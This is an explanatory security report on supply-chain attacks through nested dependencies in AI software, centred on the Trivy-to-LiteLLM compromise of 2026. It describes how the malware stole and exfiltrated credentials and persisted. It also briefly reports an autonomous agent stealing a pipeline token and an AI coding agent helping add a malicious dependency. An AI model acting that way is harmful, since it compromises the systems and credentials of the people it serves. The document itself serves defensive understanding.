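# Nested third-party dependencies in AI systems as a way in for attackers

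## How an outside component becomes a way in

AI systems consist largely of parts that other people made. A company that builds a customer-service assistant, for example, usually writes a fairly small amount of code and takes the rest from outside, including the library that connects to the language model, the software that handles web requests, and often the model too. Each of these is a dependency, meaning a library, model, tool or service made by someone else that a company needs to build or run its system. A nested dependency, which programmers mostly call a "transitive dependency", is a dependency of a dependency, at any depth.

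The company chose the first layer of dependencies but may never have heard of the people behind the deeper ones. Their code still runs on the company's machines, generally with the same permissions as the company's own code. This makes the deeper layers useful for initial access, the stage of an attack in which the attacker first gets into the victim's systems. An attacker who controls a small library four levels down does not have to send anyone at the company a phishing email or guess a password, because the company itself downloads the library.

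### The parts of an AI application

The drawing shows an invented but ordinary AI application. Each item needs the items indented beneath it.

```
customer-service assistant
├── agent framework          direct
│   └── model gateway        nested
│       └── web framework    nested
├── model file               direct
├── MCP server               direct
└── hosted service           direct
```

An agent framework is a library that lets a language model work through a task in steps and call other programs. Here it relies on a model gateway, software that passes an organisation's requests to many AI providers and therefore holds the organisation's keys to all of them. The gateway accepts requests over a network, so it needs a web framework, general-purpose code for handling such requests. The company's programmers asked only for the agent framework by name, and the gateway that holds the keys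 was installed with it.

Besides ordinary libraries, the outside components include model files, MCP servers and hosted services. A model file contains the numbers that a model learned in training, and programmers often download it from a public site. An MCP server is a small program that gives an AI assistant access to a tool or data source through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for such connections. A hosted service runs on its owner's computers. A company that uses a hosted sales chat tool, for example, installs nothing but gives the tool standing access to its customer database. All of these components have dependencies too, and the company cannot see what the hosted service runs on.

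### How an installer chooses versions

Programmers' tools download libraries from a package registry, a public store such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. The main registries hold millions of packages, according to AWS's *Defending against supply chain attacks like Chalk/Debug and the Shai-Hulud worm*.

Programmers often specify a range of acceptable versions for a library, and the installer picks one. *Dependency Resolution*, in the manual for Python's standard installer, pip, gives the example of a package called "tea" that needs "spoon" and version 1.6.0 or later of "cup". pip selects the newest release of tea, reads its list of dependencies, selects the newest release of each, and then does the same for their dependencies. If the newest cup, 3.22.0, is incompatible with the chosen spoon, pip tries 3.21.0, then 3.20.0, and so on until it finds a version that works. Another installer,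 uv, also generally prefers the latest version, according to Astral's *Resolver internals*.

Two installations of the same application, a day apart, can contain different code even though nobody at the company changed anything. This makes it effective for an attacker to publish a malicious release, which is a version containing planted code under the name of a genuine package. If the attacker gives it the next version number, it falls inside most version ranges, and installers start fetching it at once, even for people who have never heard of the package and depend on it through several others.

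The usual remedy is pinning, which means naming the exact version to install. Pinning only the agent framework does little, because the framework's own dependency list may still allow any gateway version from 1.0 up. A lockfile records the exact version of every direct and nested package, and usually its checksum, a short fingerprint of a file's contents. Real Python describes pylock.toml, a lockfile format for Python that different installers can share.

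Anyone who pins a dependency by version number alone must still trust the registry, the certificates that prove its identity, and its refusal to let a package change without a new version number, according to pip's *Repeatable Installs*. PyPI enforces that last rule. In July 2026 it also began rejecting new files for any release older than 14 days, according to *Batten Down Your Packages*, a report from Google's threat intelligence group (Vanderlee and Carrera, 2026). An attacker with stolen publishing rights can therefore no longer add a file to an old version that people have pinned. Checksums catch a swapped file, but they don't help if the release was already malicious when someone made the lockfile, because the lockfile then pins the malicious release.

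Much of this installing happens with no person present. A build pipeline, often called CI/CD, is a set of automated jobs that test, package and publish software, and it may run the installer many times a day. The pipeline holds access tokens, which are secret strings that let a program act on an account without a password. These tokens may allow it to publish to a registry or open the company's cloud account. Whatever the pipeline installs runs in the same environment as those tokens. Until July 2026, npm ran packages' installation scripts by default, before anyone had used the library. Vanderlee and Carrera advise giving automated jobs tokens that expire within minutes and limiting programmers' personal tokens to seven days, so that a stolen token soon stops working.

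A model file can also run code. Some model files use pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. Saving turns an object into a stream of bytes, and loading rebuilds the object from that stream. Some objects can only be rebuilt by calling a function, so the format allows the stream to include an instruction to call a function with particular values. Whoever wrote the file chose the function, and it runs during loading, before the user has a model to inspect. Python's *pickle* documentation warns that malicious data can execute arbitrary code in this way and tells programmers to load only data they trust. The danger is the same when two programs send each other pickled messages over a network.

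### Three routes in

When an application inherits an accidental flaw from a component, an attacker can exploit it by sending the application input that triggers the flaw. An attacker can also plant code in a component, for instance by publishing a malicious release, and wait for victims to install it. A third method is to use the access that a connected service already has. The attacker breaks into the service's provider, takes the tokens that customers gave it, and enters the customers' systems as if the service were doing its normal work. This can succeed even when the customers' own software has no flaws.

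MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' methods, and ATLAS, a companion catalogue for attacks on AI systems. Security companies use the catalogues' labels to compare incidents. The current edition of ATT&CK, version 20, came out on 13 October 2026, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). This edition lists all three routes under initial access, but under different techniques.

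| Route | ATT&CK technique | ATLAS technique |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit an accidental flaw | Exploit Public-Facing Application (T1190) | Exploit Public-Facing Application (AML.T0049) |
| Plant code in a component | Compromise Software Dependencies and Development Tools (T1195.001) | AI Supply Chain Compromise (AML.T0010) |
| Use a connected service's access | Trusted Relationship (T1199), often with Valid Accounts (T1078) | Valid Accounts (AML.T0012) |

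Writers on this subject cite technique T1195.001 most often. In this technique, attackers "manipulate software dependencies and development tools prior to receipt by a final consumer", according to MITRE's *Supply Chain Compromise*, last revised on 3 November 2026. The entry covers packages on PyPI and npm, components of build pipelines, and now the instruction files that AI coding agents load. It uses the term "second-order" compromise for cases where attackers use a compromised pipeline to tamper with the software it produces.

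Accidental flaws fall under MITRE's *Exploit Public-Facing Application* (2018). Its examples include Log4j, a Java logging library embedded in a great many products, and Ray, a framework for spreading AI workloads over many machines. Attackers used a flaw in Ray servers open to the internet to steal computing power. The entry and its ATLAS version cover only systems that an attacker can reach from outside. For connected services, MITRE's *Trusted Relationship* (2018) describes attackers who breach organisations with access to the intended victim. For example, the espionage group Hafnium used stolen keys from cloud application providers to reach those providers' customers.

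The July 2026 release of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020) is more specific about AI. Its entry on AI software states that attackers may target the dependency chains of frameworks such as PyTorch and LangChain. A separate entry covers model files and notes that loading a model often means executing saved code. Another covers agent tools, including MCP servers.

MITRE's advice differs by route. It recommends regular updates to guard against accidental flaws. For planted code, it recommends locking dependencies to specific versions instead of taking the latest one at every build. A company that only updates regularly will sometimes install a malicious release within minutes of its publication, while one that only locks versions will keep running software with known flaws. Neither measure helps much against a thief using a connected service's token. For that, MITRE suggests limiting what the third party's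 accounts may do and separating systems that do not need to communicate.

Attackers also combine routes, as in the March 2026 compromise of LiteLLM, a widely used model gateway, which started from a security scanner.

### An early case: torchtriton, December 2022

The best-known early example in AI is simple enough to show how planted code travels. It involved PyTorch, one of the main libraries for building and training models. Besides stable releases, PyTorch's developers publish "nightly" builds with the latest changes. At the end of 2022, the nightly builds needed a package named torchtriton, which the developers kept on their own index and not on PyPI.

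The name was therefore free on PyPI, and somebody registered it. When a user installed the nightly build, pip found two packages called torchtriton and installed the public one because, according to PyTorch's statement, PyPI took precedence over the project's index. The uploader did not have to break into PyTorch or PyPI. Wiz (2022), a cloud security company, classes the case as dependency confusion, the usual term for an outsider's package taking the place of a private one with the same name.

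The false package contained a program that collected the machine's name, the user's name and the environment variables, where programmers often keep access tokens. It also read the first 1,000 files in the user's home directory and the folder of keys for logging in to other machines. It sent out all of this except files of about 100 kilobytes or more, disguising the data as lookups of internet addresses. Anyone who installed the nightly build on Linux through pip between 25 and 30 December was exposed.

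The stable releases were unaffected, and PyTorch said the program ran only when someone's code explicitly imported the triton package, which PyTorch did not do by default. The developers learned of the problem on the afternoon of Friday 30 December. They renamed the dependency pytorch-triton and registered a dummy package under the new name on PyPI so that nobody could repeat the attack. Wiz reports that the uploader later claimed to have meant no harm and to have deleted the data. People whose login keys had been taken had little reason to rely on that claim, and the sensible course was to replace the keys.

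### The odds across many packages

Torchtriton was one package among many in a PyTorch installation. Suppose that each package has the same probability *p* of being compromised in a given year, and that the packages are independent of each other. The chance that one package stays clean is 1 − *p*. The chance that all *n* of them stay clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance that at least one is compromised is

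1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each package independently had a 0.1% chance of being compromised in a given year (an invented figure), an application with 50 packages would have a 4.9% chance of containing at least one compromised package that year. With 500 packages, the chance would be 39%. A risk that looks negligible for a single library can therefore be substantial across a large dependency graph, where most packages are usually nested dependencies.

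The formula is crude. Popular packages attract more attackers than obscure ones. A compromised package harms only those who install the bad version while it is available, and a company with a good lockfile may never install it. The formula's most serious flaw is the assumption that compromises are independent. Malicious releases very often steal access tokens, and some of those tokens belong to people who publish other packages, which attackers can then compromise too.

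If the 500 packages in the example fall into ten groups of 50, and anyone who breaks into one package finds the keys to the other 49 in its group, the chance of at least one compromise is still 39%, because the first break-in is no more likely than before. But the expected number of compromised packages rises from 0.5 to about 24. If the keys can also come from packages that the application does not use, the chance of at least one compromise is higher than 39%, because attackers can also start from packages outside the 500.

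Recent campaigns have worked roughly this way. Vanderlee and Carrera single out worms (malicious code that spreads by itself) and "iterative compromises" as features of the very large campaigns of 2025 and early 2026.

### Who has been attacking, and how much

Before 2025, most discussion focused on a few famous break-ins at software vendors. In 2020 Russian spies tampered with SolarWinds products, and in 2023 a North Korean group did the same to 3CX. Vanderlee and Carrera find that such attacks remain rare. Most of the far-reaching supply chain compromises that Google tracked in 2025 and early 2026 went through open-source packages and developer tools (category T1195.001). Google states with high confidence that this is a significant expansion over earlier years and expects more of it.

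Poisoning an open-source package takes much less planning than breaking into a vendor and reaches a comparable number of victims, but other people usually spot and publicise a malicious package far sooner. Vendor break-ins are rarer but can do more damage in a single case. In the worst one that Google describes, North Korean attackers got into the computer of a developer at a cryptocurrency company, altered the company's software, and stole about $1.4 billion from a customer.

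Google also cites a count by the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, in which malicious packages increased more than fifteenfold (by 1,444%) from 2024 to 2025. The incidents themselves are stronger evidence, because the count does not show how many people installed the packages. It also includes only packages that someone found and reported, so better searching will have contributed to the increase.

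From February to May 2026 a criminal group, TeamPCP, compromised packages on PyPI and npm, as well as container images on Docker Hub. It mostly used them to steal credentials, which it sold or shared with extortion gangs. While helping victims, Google's staff saw the group try to move from compromised AI software into the rest of the network.

In March 2026, attackers compromised axios, a JavaScript library for making web requests with over 100 million downloads a week. They tricked its maintainer, took over his account and published new versions with an added dependency that installed a backdoor. The harmful code therefore sat one level below the package that people had chosen to trust. The npm registry removed the bad versions within three hours, but Google ended up helping affected customers in at least 13 countries. Tens of thousands of other packages depend on axios, and the bad update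 reached several of them.

Google attributes the axios attack to a North Korean group that it long tracked as UNC1069, and Microsoft links it to a group it calls Sapphire Sleet. The Record's *North Korean hackers behind major open-source supply chain attacks, Amazon says* explains that the two labels overlap. On 29 July 2026, AWS's *Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks* linked the same group to three earlier cases, involving the npm packages typo-crypto (March 2025) and debug and chalk (September 2025). Hardly anyone downloaded the poisoned typo-crypto, and Amazon believes it was a rehearsal. The debug and chalk attacks affected roughly one in ten cloud environments within two hours, according to Wiz figures quoted by Amazon.

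Amazon bases the link to the North Korean group on reused code, shared methods and traces of the servers that controlled the malware, and it claims only medium confidence. On 11 August it withdrew its statement that the attackers had tricked a maintainer in the typo-crypto case, but it still says they did so for debug, chalk and axios. Several companies agree about axios, while Amazon was the first to publicly link the other three packages to the group. These four packages are a small part of the wave of attacks, much of which, including TeamPCP's campaign, is unrelated to this group. MITRE also lists Mastra, a framework for building AI agents, as a target of the North Koreans.

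AWS describes some newer methods that are hard to catch by checking dependencies one at a time. Attackers now split a malicious program across several packages that each look harmless alone. One holds an encrypted blob that looks like configuration, another holds the code to decrypt it, and a third, often published later, fetches and runs the result. Other packages are harmless when they arrive but load a script or settings from a server the attacker controls. The attacker can change that script or those settings at any time without a new release. A lockfile does not catch the change, because the package on disk still matches its checksum.

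AI coding assistants have also begun to choose dependencies. Sometimes they recommend a package that does not exist, and an attacker can register the invented name and wait for someone to install it, a practice called slopsquatting. Assistants can also pick a malicious package that does exist. Vanderlee and Carrera relay a case in which North Korean attackers uploaded cryptocurrency-themed packages, and an AI coding agent helped write the change that made one of them a dependency of a legitimate trading project.

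## LiteLLM, March 2026: from a security scanner to thousands of users

LiteLLM is an open-source model gateway that connects programs to more than 100 language models. Programmers and their build pipelines install it 15 to 20 million times a week, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026). Many get it as a nested dependency of agent frameworks, MCP servers and other AI tools. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, without changing LiteLLM's source code. They used a publishing token they had obtained through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers ran on their own software.

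### The break-in at Trivy

Trivy is a free tool that scans software for known flaws. Its owner, Aqua Security, develops it on GitHub, a site where programmers store code and run build pipelines. In late February 2026, a faulty setting in one of Trivy's automated jobs on GitHub exposed the project's secrets to outsiders. An autonomous agent called hackerbot-claw used the fault to steal a token with extensive rights, according to SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026). SOCRadar, a threat intelligence company, says TeamPCP did not steal this token itself, but Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026) lists the agent among TeamPCP's tools, so it is unclear who was behind the first theft.

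Aqua replaced its credentials on 1 March, but not all at once. The intruder could still get in with the old ones that still worked, and may have seen some of the new tokens. TeamPCP used this access nearly three weeks later.

At 17:43 UTC on 19 March, the group changed 76 of the 77 version tags of trivy-action, the component that runs Trivy inside GitHub pipelines. A tag is a label attached to a particular state of the code, and anyone with enough rights over a project can move it. Pipelines that specified one of these versions by its tag now received the attackers' code, though their owners may well have thought they had pinned the version. PyPI's staff advise pinning such components by the fingerprint of the code, because nobody can move a fingerprint to different code.

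Four minutes later, the group used Trivy's release process to publish a malicious version of the scanner, 0.69.4. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) recounts that the process distributed it through all the usual channels, including Linux packages. The planted code in the pipeline component searched memory and files for credentials and sent them to a web address that resembled Aqua's. If sending failed and the code had found a usable GitHub token, it created a public repository and uploaded the stolen data there.

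The token stopped working at 22:42 that evening. On 22 March, however, more malicious Trivy images appeared on Docker Hub, a public store for packaged software, and stayed up until the early hours of 23 March.

The attackers were already using the credentials they had collected. From 20 March they released self-spreading code through npm packages, including 28 from a publisher called EmilGroup and 16 from OpenGov. On 22 March a script from the same infrastructure tried to wipe machines that appeared to be Iranian. On 23 March the group compromised tools made by Checkmarx, another security company. Datadog Security Labs describes each stage as reusing access or methods from the one before.

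Trend Micro, a security company, found that the campaign did not specifically target AI. The attackers could reach LiteLLM because its developers used Trivy. But they did prepare for LiteLLM specifically. According to Snyk, somebody registered a web address that looked like LiteLLM's on 23 March, and the malicious versions sent their stolen data there the next day.

### From the scanner to the publishing token

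In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer blame three features of their own build pipeline for making it possible for a scanner to reach the keys to the whole project (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026).

The pipeline installed Trivy without pinning its version, so it took the malicious version when that became available. All the pipeline's steps shared one environment, so the scanner had access to secrets intended for other jobs. These included long-lived credentials for publishing to PyPI and to two stores for packaged software, all kept in environment variables that the malicious Trivy could read directly.

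Changing any of these would probably have stopped the attack or made it much harder. An older, pinned version of Trivy would have been clean. A scanner running in its own environment would have had no access to publishing credentials. Credentials that expired within minutes would have been useless by the time the attackers wanted to publish.

Accounts differ on where the theft happened. Snyk places it in LiteLLM's GitHub pipeline, but Dholakia and Jaff, writing for LiteLLM, state that everything ran on CircleCI, a different service, and the company should know where its own pipeline ran. Accounts also differ on whether the infected build published the malicious versions itself. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) states that the attackers bypassed the official process and uploaded the packages straight to PyPI. This fits the other evidence better, because neither version had a matching release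 on GitHub and LiteLLM found no malicious code in the main branch of its repository.

The upload used a genuine credential, so the packages looked genuine to installers and would have passed pip's checksum verification, as Snyk points out.

FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* argues that Trusted Publishers, which LiteLLM adopted after the incident, would have prevented the attack. Under this system, PyPI accepts uploads from a named build pipeline that uses short-lived credentials. This would have made a copied token useless, but an attacker who took over the pipeline could still have published releases.

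### How the two versions differed

Some programmers use LiteLLM as a library inside their own program. Others run it as a proxy, a server that handles a whole organisation's requests to AI providers. Version 1.82.7, uploaded at 10:39 UTC, had the planted code in the proxy's main file. The code ran only when a program loaded that file, so it did not run for programmers who used only the library.

The attackers uploaded 1.82.8 at 10:52. It contained the same code in the proxy and added a startup file. In a little-known feature of Python, a .pth file in the folder for installed packages can run a line of code every time Python starts. Any Python program in the same environment would therefore set off the malware, even one unrelated to LiteLLM. Installers, code editors and build pipelines start Python frequently, so in practice installing 1.82.8 was enough to trigger it. Snyk noted at the time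 that Python's developers had acknowledged the risk of such files but had not removed it.

Once running, the malware searched the machine for anything that gave access to other systems or accounts. It took environment variables, the keys used to log in to other machines, credentials for Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, database passwords, command histories and cryptocurrency wallets. SOCRadar, citing another company's analysis, reports that it also looked for keys to AI services, explicitly including OpenAI's and Anthropic's. The malware encrypted what it found and sent it to the lookalike address.

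The malware then installed a backdoor under a name suggesting a routine monitoring program. Every five minutes, the backdoor checked the attackers' server for a new program to run. When Snyk examined it, the server was returning YouTube addresses, but the attackers could have replaced these with a harmful program at any time. Uninstalling LiteLLM did not remove the backdoor.

If the malware found the right token on a machine managed by Kubernetes, a system for running programs across a cluster of computers, it read the secrets of the whole cluster and tried to install the backdoor on every computer in it. A single infected job could therefore compromise an organisation's entire cluster.

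### One victim, minute by minute

That morning, Callum McMahon, an engineer at the software company FutureSearch, was running Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant. Cursor was set up to use an old MCP server that FutureSearch had mostly retired. McMahon had not asked for LiteLLM, but the server depended on it and set no upper limit on the version.

Programs such as Cursor and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, usually start local MCP servers through a launcher, uvx for Python or npx for JavaScript. The launcher downloads the server's package and everything it depends on, then runs it. The user doesn't have to type an install command and may not notice the download. FutureSearch's *How a Poisoned litellm Package Compromised an MCP Server in Cursor* rightly calls the root cause "mundane". A launcher fetched the newest version of a library, as it does for many people every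 day. Much of the worry about MCP servers concerns hidden text that tricks a language model into doing something harmful, but this attack didn't involve tricking a model.

The times from 10:52 to 12:04 below come from FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* (2026), and the others from Snyk and PyPI.

| Time (UTC) | What happened on 24 March |
|---|---|
| 10:39 | Attackers upload version 1.82.7 |
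| 10:52 | Attackers upload version 1.82.8 |
| 10:58 | Cursor starts the MCP server, and uvx downloads 1.82.8 |
| 11:07 | The malware begins to install its backdoor |
| 11:09 | McMahon forces the machine to shut down, with about 11,000 processes running |
| 11:13 | He begins to investigate with Claude Code |
| 11:40 | They find the malicious file in the LiteLLM package |
| 11:58 | A fresh download shows that the version is still on PyPI, and he emails PyPI |
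| 12:00 | He emails LiteLLM |
| 12:02 | FutureSearch publishes a warning |
| 12:04 | He shares it on Reddit |
| 12:44 | Attackers flood the discussion on GitHub and close it |
| about 13:11 | PyPI quarantines the package, so that nobody can install it |
| 15:27 | The malicious versions are gone and PyPI lifts the quarantine |

McMahon noticed the infection only because the attackers had made a mistake. The startup file launched a second copy of Python to do the stealing. That copy also read the startup file, so it launched a third, and so on until the laptop had no memory left. According to FutureSearch, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy remarked that the malware would have gone unnoticed for much longer without this error.

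Before it suspected an attack, Claude Code attributed the flood of processes first to its own way of running commands and later to the editor's automatic update. It recognised the malware after searching the installed packages for the code that McMahon had photographed on his screen. It then explained what the program did, helped to check it in an isolated environment and found the addresses for reporting it. FutureSearch published a warning within half an hour of finding the file.

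The forced shutdown interrupted the backdoor's installation and left an empty file. By then the malware may have sent off McMahon's login keys, cloud credentials and database passwords, and Claude Code advised replacing all of them. A search of the company's Kubernetes cluster found no sign of an intrusion. But when McMahon reopened Cursor later in the same session, it triggered the malicious package again, because deleting the package had not removed the editor's instruction to start the MCP server. He had to clear the files a second time.

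His own project on the same laptop was safe because it used LiteLLM 1.70.4 and excluded versions 1.77.3 and later. The infection came through the retired server, which nobody was looking after closely.

FutureSearch has since moved its MCP server to a remote machine, so users no longer run the code themselves. This keeps a poisoned dependency away from their files and leaves one installation to check instead of many. The server still has the dependency, though, and users must now trust the company to keep it secure.

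Meanwhile, the attackers tried to bury the warning. According to Snyk, at 12:44 they posted 88 comments from 73 accounts within 102 seconds on the GitHub page discussing the compromise. The accounts belonged to real programmers whose credentials the attackers had obtained earlier. The attackers then closed the discussion from a LiteLLM maintainer's account, which shows they had more than a PyPI token. Users opened a new page and continued the discussion elsewhere.

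### How long the versions were available

LiteLLM puts the exposure at about 40 minutes, FutureSearch at 46 minutes, and Snyk at about three hours. All three count from 10:39, when the first malicious version appeared, but they disagree about when PyPI stopped people from installing it.

The two shorter figures cannot be right. They put the quarantine at about 11:19 and at 11:25, but McMahon downloaded a fresh copy of 1.82.8 from PyPI at 11:58. FutureSearch documents this download, although the 46-minute window in its own later count ended before it.

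PyPI says the exposure lasted 2 hours and 32 minutes and the first report arrived 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload. With the upload at 10:39, this puts the first report at 11:58, exactly when McMahon wrote to PyPI's security team, and the quarantine at about 13:11. Snyk puts the quarantine at about 13:38, but PyPI carried it out and is the better source for its timing, so the best figure for the exposure is about two and a half hours.

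A company that searched its records only for the first 40 minutes would have missed nearly two hours in which its pipelines could have fetched the malware. LiteLLM's notice gave the 40-minute figure but told users to check everything installed up to 16:00, which covered the missing period. Security companies were still repeating the 40-minute figure in August.

### Counting downloads and dependent packages

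Soon after the attack, FutureSearch tried to measure its reach using PyPI's public download logs. It counted 46,996 downloads of the malicious versions in the 46 minutes from 10:39 to 11:25, including 14,532 of version 1.82.7 and 32,464 of version 1.82.8. According to FutureSearch, version 1.82.8 alone had about six times as many downloads as any safe version. People who received the malicious versions more often used the installer pip, while those who received safe versions more often used uv, in many cases with a lockfile.

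PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads over the whole period and used the figure to estimate how many people were installing LiteLLM without pinning a version. LiteLLM is usually installed about 1,700 times a minute. The malicious versions averaged roughly 780 installations a minute, so PyPI concluded that between 40% and 50% of all installations were taking the latest version.

The number of downloads can be higher or lower than the number of victims. A single company's build pipeline may download a package dozens of times a day, and security researchers download packages to inspect them without running them. McMahon's test copy at 11:58 falls within PyPI's period but infected nobody. However, an organisation may also download a package once and install that copy on many machines.

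FutureSearch overstates the evidence by treating 23,142 pip downloads of version 1.82.8 as 23,142 environments in which the malware ran. A download of version 1.82.7 is even weaker evidence that the malware ran, because the malicious code in that version ran only if somebody loaded the proxy.

FutureSearch then found 2,337 packages on PyPI that listed LiteLLM as a direct dependency. It compared their release dates with the time of the attack to see which version rules applied that morning.

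| What the package's rule allowed | Packages | Share | Allowed a malicious version? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any version | 283 | 12% | Yes |
| Any version above a minimum | 1,388 | 59% | Yes |
| A range with an upper limit above 1.82.x | 383 | 16% | Yes |
| A range with an upper limit below 1.82.x | 74 | 3% | No |
| One exact, safe version | 209 | 9% | No |

In total, 2,054 packages (88%) allowed the malicious versions, but some of them may not have led anyone to install one. Perhaps nobody installed a given package during the attack, or everyone who did used a lockfile made the week before. The count also gives a tiny experimental package the same weight as a popular framework.

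The survey also undercounts the problem because it covers only packages that depend on LiteLLM directly. A popular framework that allowed the bad versions would have passed them on to everything built on top of it. FutureSearch acknowledges this and did not trace the deeper layers, where nested dependencies would have mattered most.

Library authors have good reason to allow a range of versions, so it would be unfair to read the 88% as a measure of carelessness. A library has to share an environment with other libraries, and if one required LiteLLM 1.80.0 and another required 1.81.5, nobody could install the two together. A library author's own lockfile doesn't help the library's users, because their installers read the published range. Only the person who builds the final application can set the exact version of every package, and that person usually doesn't know most of the packages involved.

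Several well-known projects moved to exclude the malicious versions within hours. According to Snyk, the agent framework CrewAI, the coding agent OpenHands, and DSPy and MLflow, which programmers use to build and manage AI applications, all did so on 24 March. The coding assistant Aider had already pinned LiteLLM to a safe version.

### Why the official Docker image was spared

Many organisations run LiteLLM from a Docker image, which bundles a program with the libraries it needs. LiteLLM reports that customers using its official image were unaffected. The image's build takes its dependencies from a list of pinned versions and does not use the LiteLLM package from PyPI, so the image did not include the malicious upload.

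Docker images that companies built themselves did not have this protection. If a company's build instructions installed LiteLLM without specifying a version, and the build ran during the attack, the image could contain the malware and carry it wherever the company deployed it.

Pinning only partly explains why the official image stayed clean. Dholakia and Jaff acknowledge that the credentials exposed to the malicious Trivy included those for publishing LiteLLM's Docker images. Attackers with working credentials could have tried to publish a malicious image too, and the pinned list would not have stopped them. LiteLLM later checked its published images against the source code and found them clean. However, *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, by Jensen and Wang, reports that on 21 October LiteLLM's release pipeline published a malicious version 1.107.0 to both PyPI and its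 container registries.

### Mercor, Meta and other victims

The best-known company with a breach linked to LiteLLM is Mercor, which supplies training data to AI developers. Mercor confirmed that the compromise had affected it, and Meta paused its work with Mercor. A credential stolen from a security scanner's developer had led, through LiteLLM's publishing token, to a breach at a supplier of training data and then to a disruption at one of the largest AI companies.

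A group calling itself Lapsus$ claimed to have taken Mercor's data, but extortion groups gain from making a theft sound large. Mercor confirmed that it was affected, which does not confirm the group's account of what it took or explain how Lapsus$ would have obtained data from a TeamPCP attack. TeamPCP sold and shared stolen credentials with extortion gangs, so a handover to Lapsus$ is plausible, but the group's claim alone is poor evidence for it.

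The same campaign also reached the European Commission, through Trivy rather than LiteLLM. SOCRadar reports that CERT-EU, the security team for the European Union's institutions, assessed with high confidence that attackers had entered one of the Commission's Amazon cloud accounts through the Trivy stage. The attackers took about 91.7 gigabytes of compressed data.

On 27 March, three days after the LiteLLM releases, attackers published two malicious versions of telnyx, a Python package for telephone services. PyPI traces both compromises to tokens exposed through Trivy. People could install the telnyx versions for 3 hours and 42 minutes.

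### The figures published in August

In August 2026 the security company CloudSEK announced that the LiteLLM attack had affected more than 2,500 organisations and 434,000 build pipelines. Both figures need correcting, but newspapers and security sites repeated them widely, for example in SecurityWeek's *Over 2,500 Organizations Impacted by LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack*.

CloudSEK obtained roughly 434,000 files from confidential sources and believed the attackers had captured them, according to The Hacker News' *Malicious LiteLLM Releases Tied to Trivy Hack May Have Exposed 2,100+ Organizations* (2026). One pipeline can produce many such files. CloudSEK described the totals as "reconstructed exposure" and warned against reading them as proof that every listed organisation had suffered a successful attack.

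SOCRadar then examined the records for 2,188 organisations and found that LiteLLM could not have caused most of the exposure. For 2,085 of them (95%), the attackers had collected data before the malicious LiteLLM versions appeared on 24 March. The earliest record dates from 18:05 on 19 March, 18 minutes after the malicious version of Trivy came out. Trivy is much more likely to be the source for these organisations.

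That leaves 103 organisations with no sign of collection before 24 March, but this is not a count of LiteLLM's victims. Some of the 103 may have been caught through Trivy, and some of the 2,085 may have installed LiteLLM later and lost more credentials. The data also come from build pipelines, so they probably miss many people like McMahon, whose infection began in an editor on his own laptop. SOCRadar's analysis undermines the claim that LiteLLM exposed 2,500 organisations but does not give a replacement figure.

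The entries for individual organisations are uneven too. SOCRadar has high confidence in 56% of its matches, but that confidence is about whose systems a file came from, not whether anyone used a credential in it. Volkswagen's entry lists 2,242 pipeline runs and no exposed secrets. Another lists 3,459 secrets in six files, which could come from a few very verbose logs. OpenAI keys turned up for 157 organisations, about 7% of the total, and Amazon cloud keys for 321.

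The correction was slow to spread. Two weeks after SOCRadar published its analysis, Krebs on Security's *Two Alleged ‘TeamPCP’ Hackers Arrested in Australia* (2026) still attributed the theft of secrets from more than 2,500 organisations to the LiteLLM attack.

Some of the stolen credentials still worked in August. TechRadar's *Massive supply chain attack sees terabytes of data* reports that the security researcher Kevin Beaumont tested some and found valid keys that their owner insisted it had replaced. At least one victim of the campaign had apparently made a mistake similar to Aqua's, whose incomplete replacement of its credentials in March had let TeamPCP back into Trivy.

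### The arrests in Australia

On 26 August 2026, police searched properties in and around Perth, Western Australia, and charged two men, aged 21 and 23, over their alleged part in TeamPCP. *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree* (Martin, 2026) reports that they face 14 charges between them, and that the authorities allege both were "principal participants" who were paid in cryptocurrency. No court had tested the allegations when police announced them.

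The main public source for the case is the press conference that the Australian Federal Police, the FBI and the Western Australian police held on 27 August, transcribed in ramimac.me's *AFP, FBI, and WAPF Joint Announcement* (2026). Commander Graeme Marshall of the federal police estimated that the malicious code had potentially compromised more than 1,000 organisations. He put the theft at more than half a million credentials and at least 300 gigabytes of data, and the cost of repairs at hundreds of millions of dollars. These estimates cover all the syndicate's activities, so they don't show how many organisations were affected through LiteLLM.

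The FBI's representative called one of the men the group's alleged leader. When asked about this, Marshall would say only that police alleged both men were members. Krebs on Security quotes Austin Larsen, an analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, as calling TeamPCP "a peer community of individually-skilled actors" with no single operator. If he is right, two arrests may not end the attacks, because other members have the same skills and possibly some of the same credentials.

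These were the first arrests in the joint investigation, and the FBI said it was investigating other people in several countries. Police had taken about 100 terabytes of data from one of the addresses and expected to find more victims in it.

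## LiteLLM, October 2026: a malicious version from the official release pipeline

On 21 October 2026, LiteLLM's own release pipeline published a malicious version, 1.107.0, to PyPI and two public stores for Docker images. LiteLLM had rebuilt the pipeline after the March attack so that stolen credentials could not lead to another malicious release. An unidentified attacker got in through a tool for running AI agents, took over an owner's account and used the rebuilt pipeline to publish the malicious version.

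### The repairs after March

In March the attackers had copied a long-lived PyPI token from a pipeline in which every job had access to every secret. Krrish Dholakia and Ishaan Jaffer, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, planned to split the pipeline into four parts (unit tests, integration tests, security scans and publishing), run each in its own environment, and replace the stored publishing credentials with short-lived ones. LiteLLM announced the new pipeline on 30 March and used it to release version 1.83.0.

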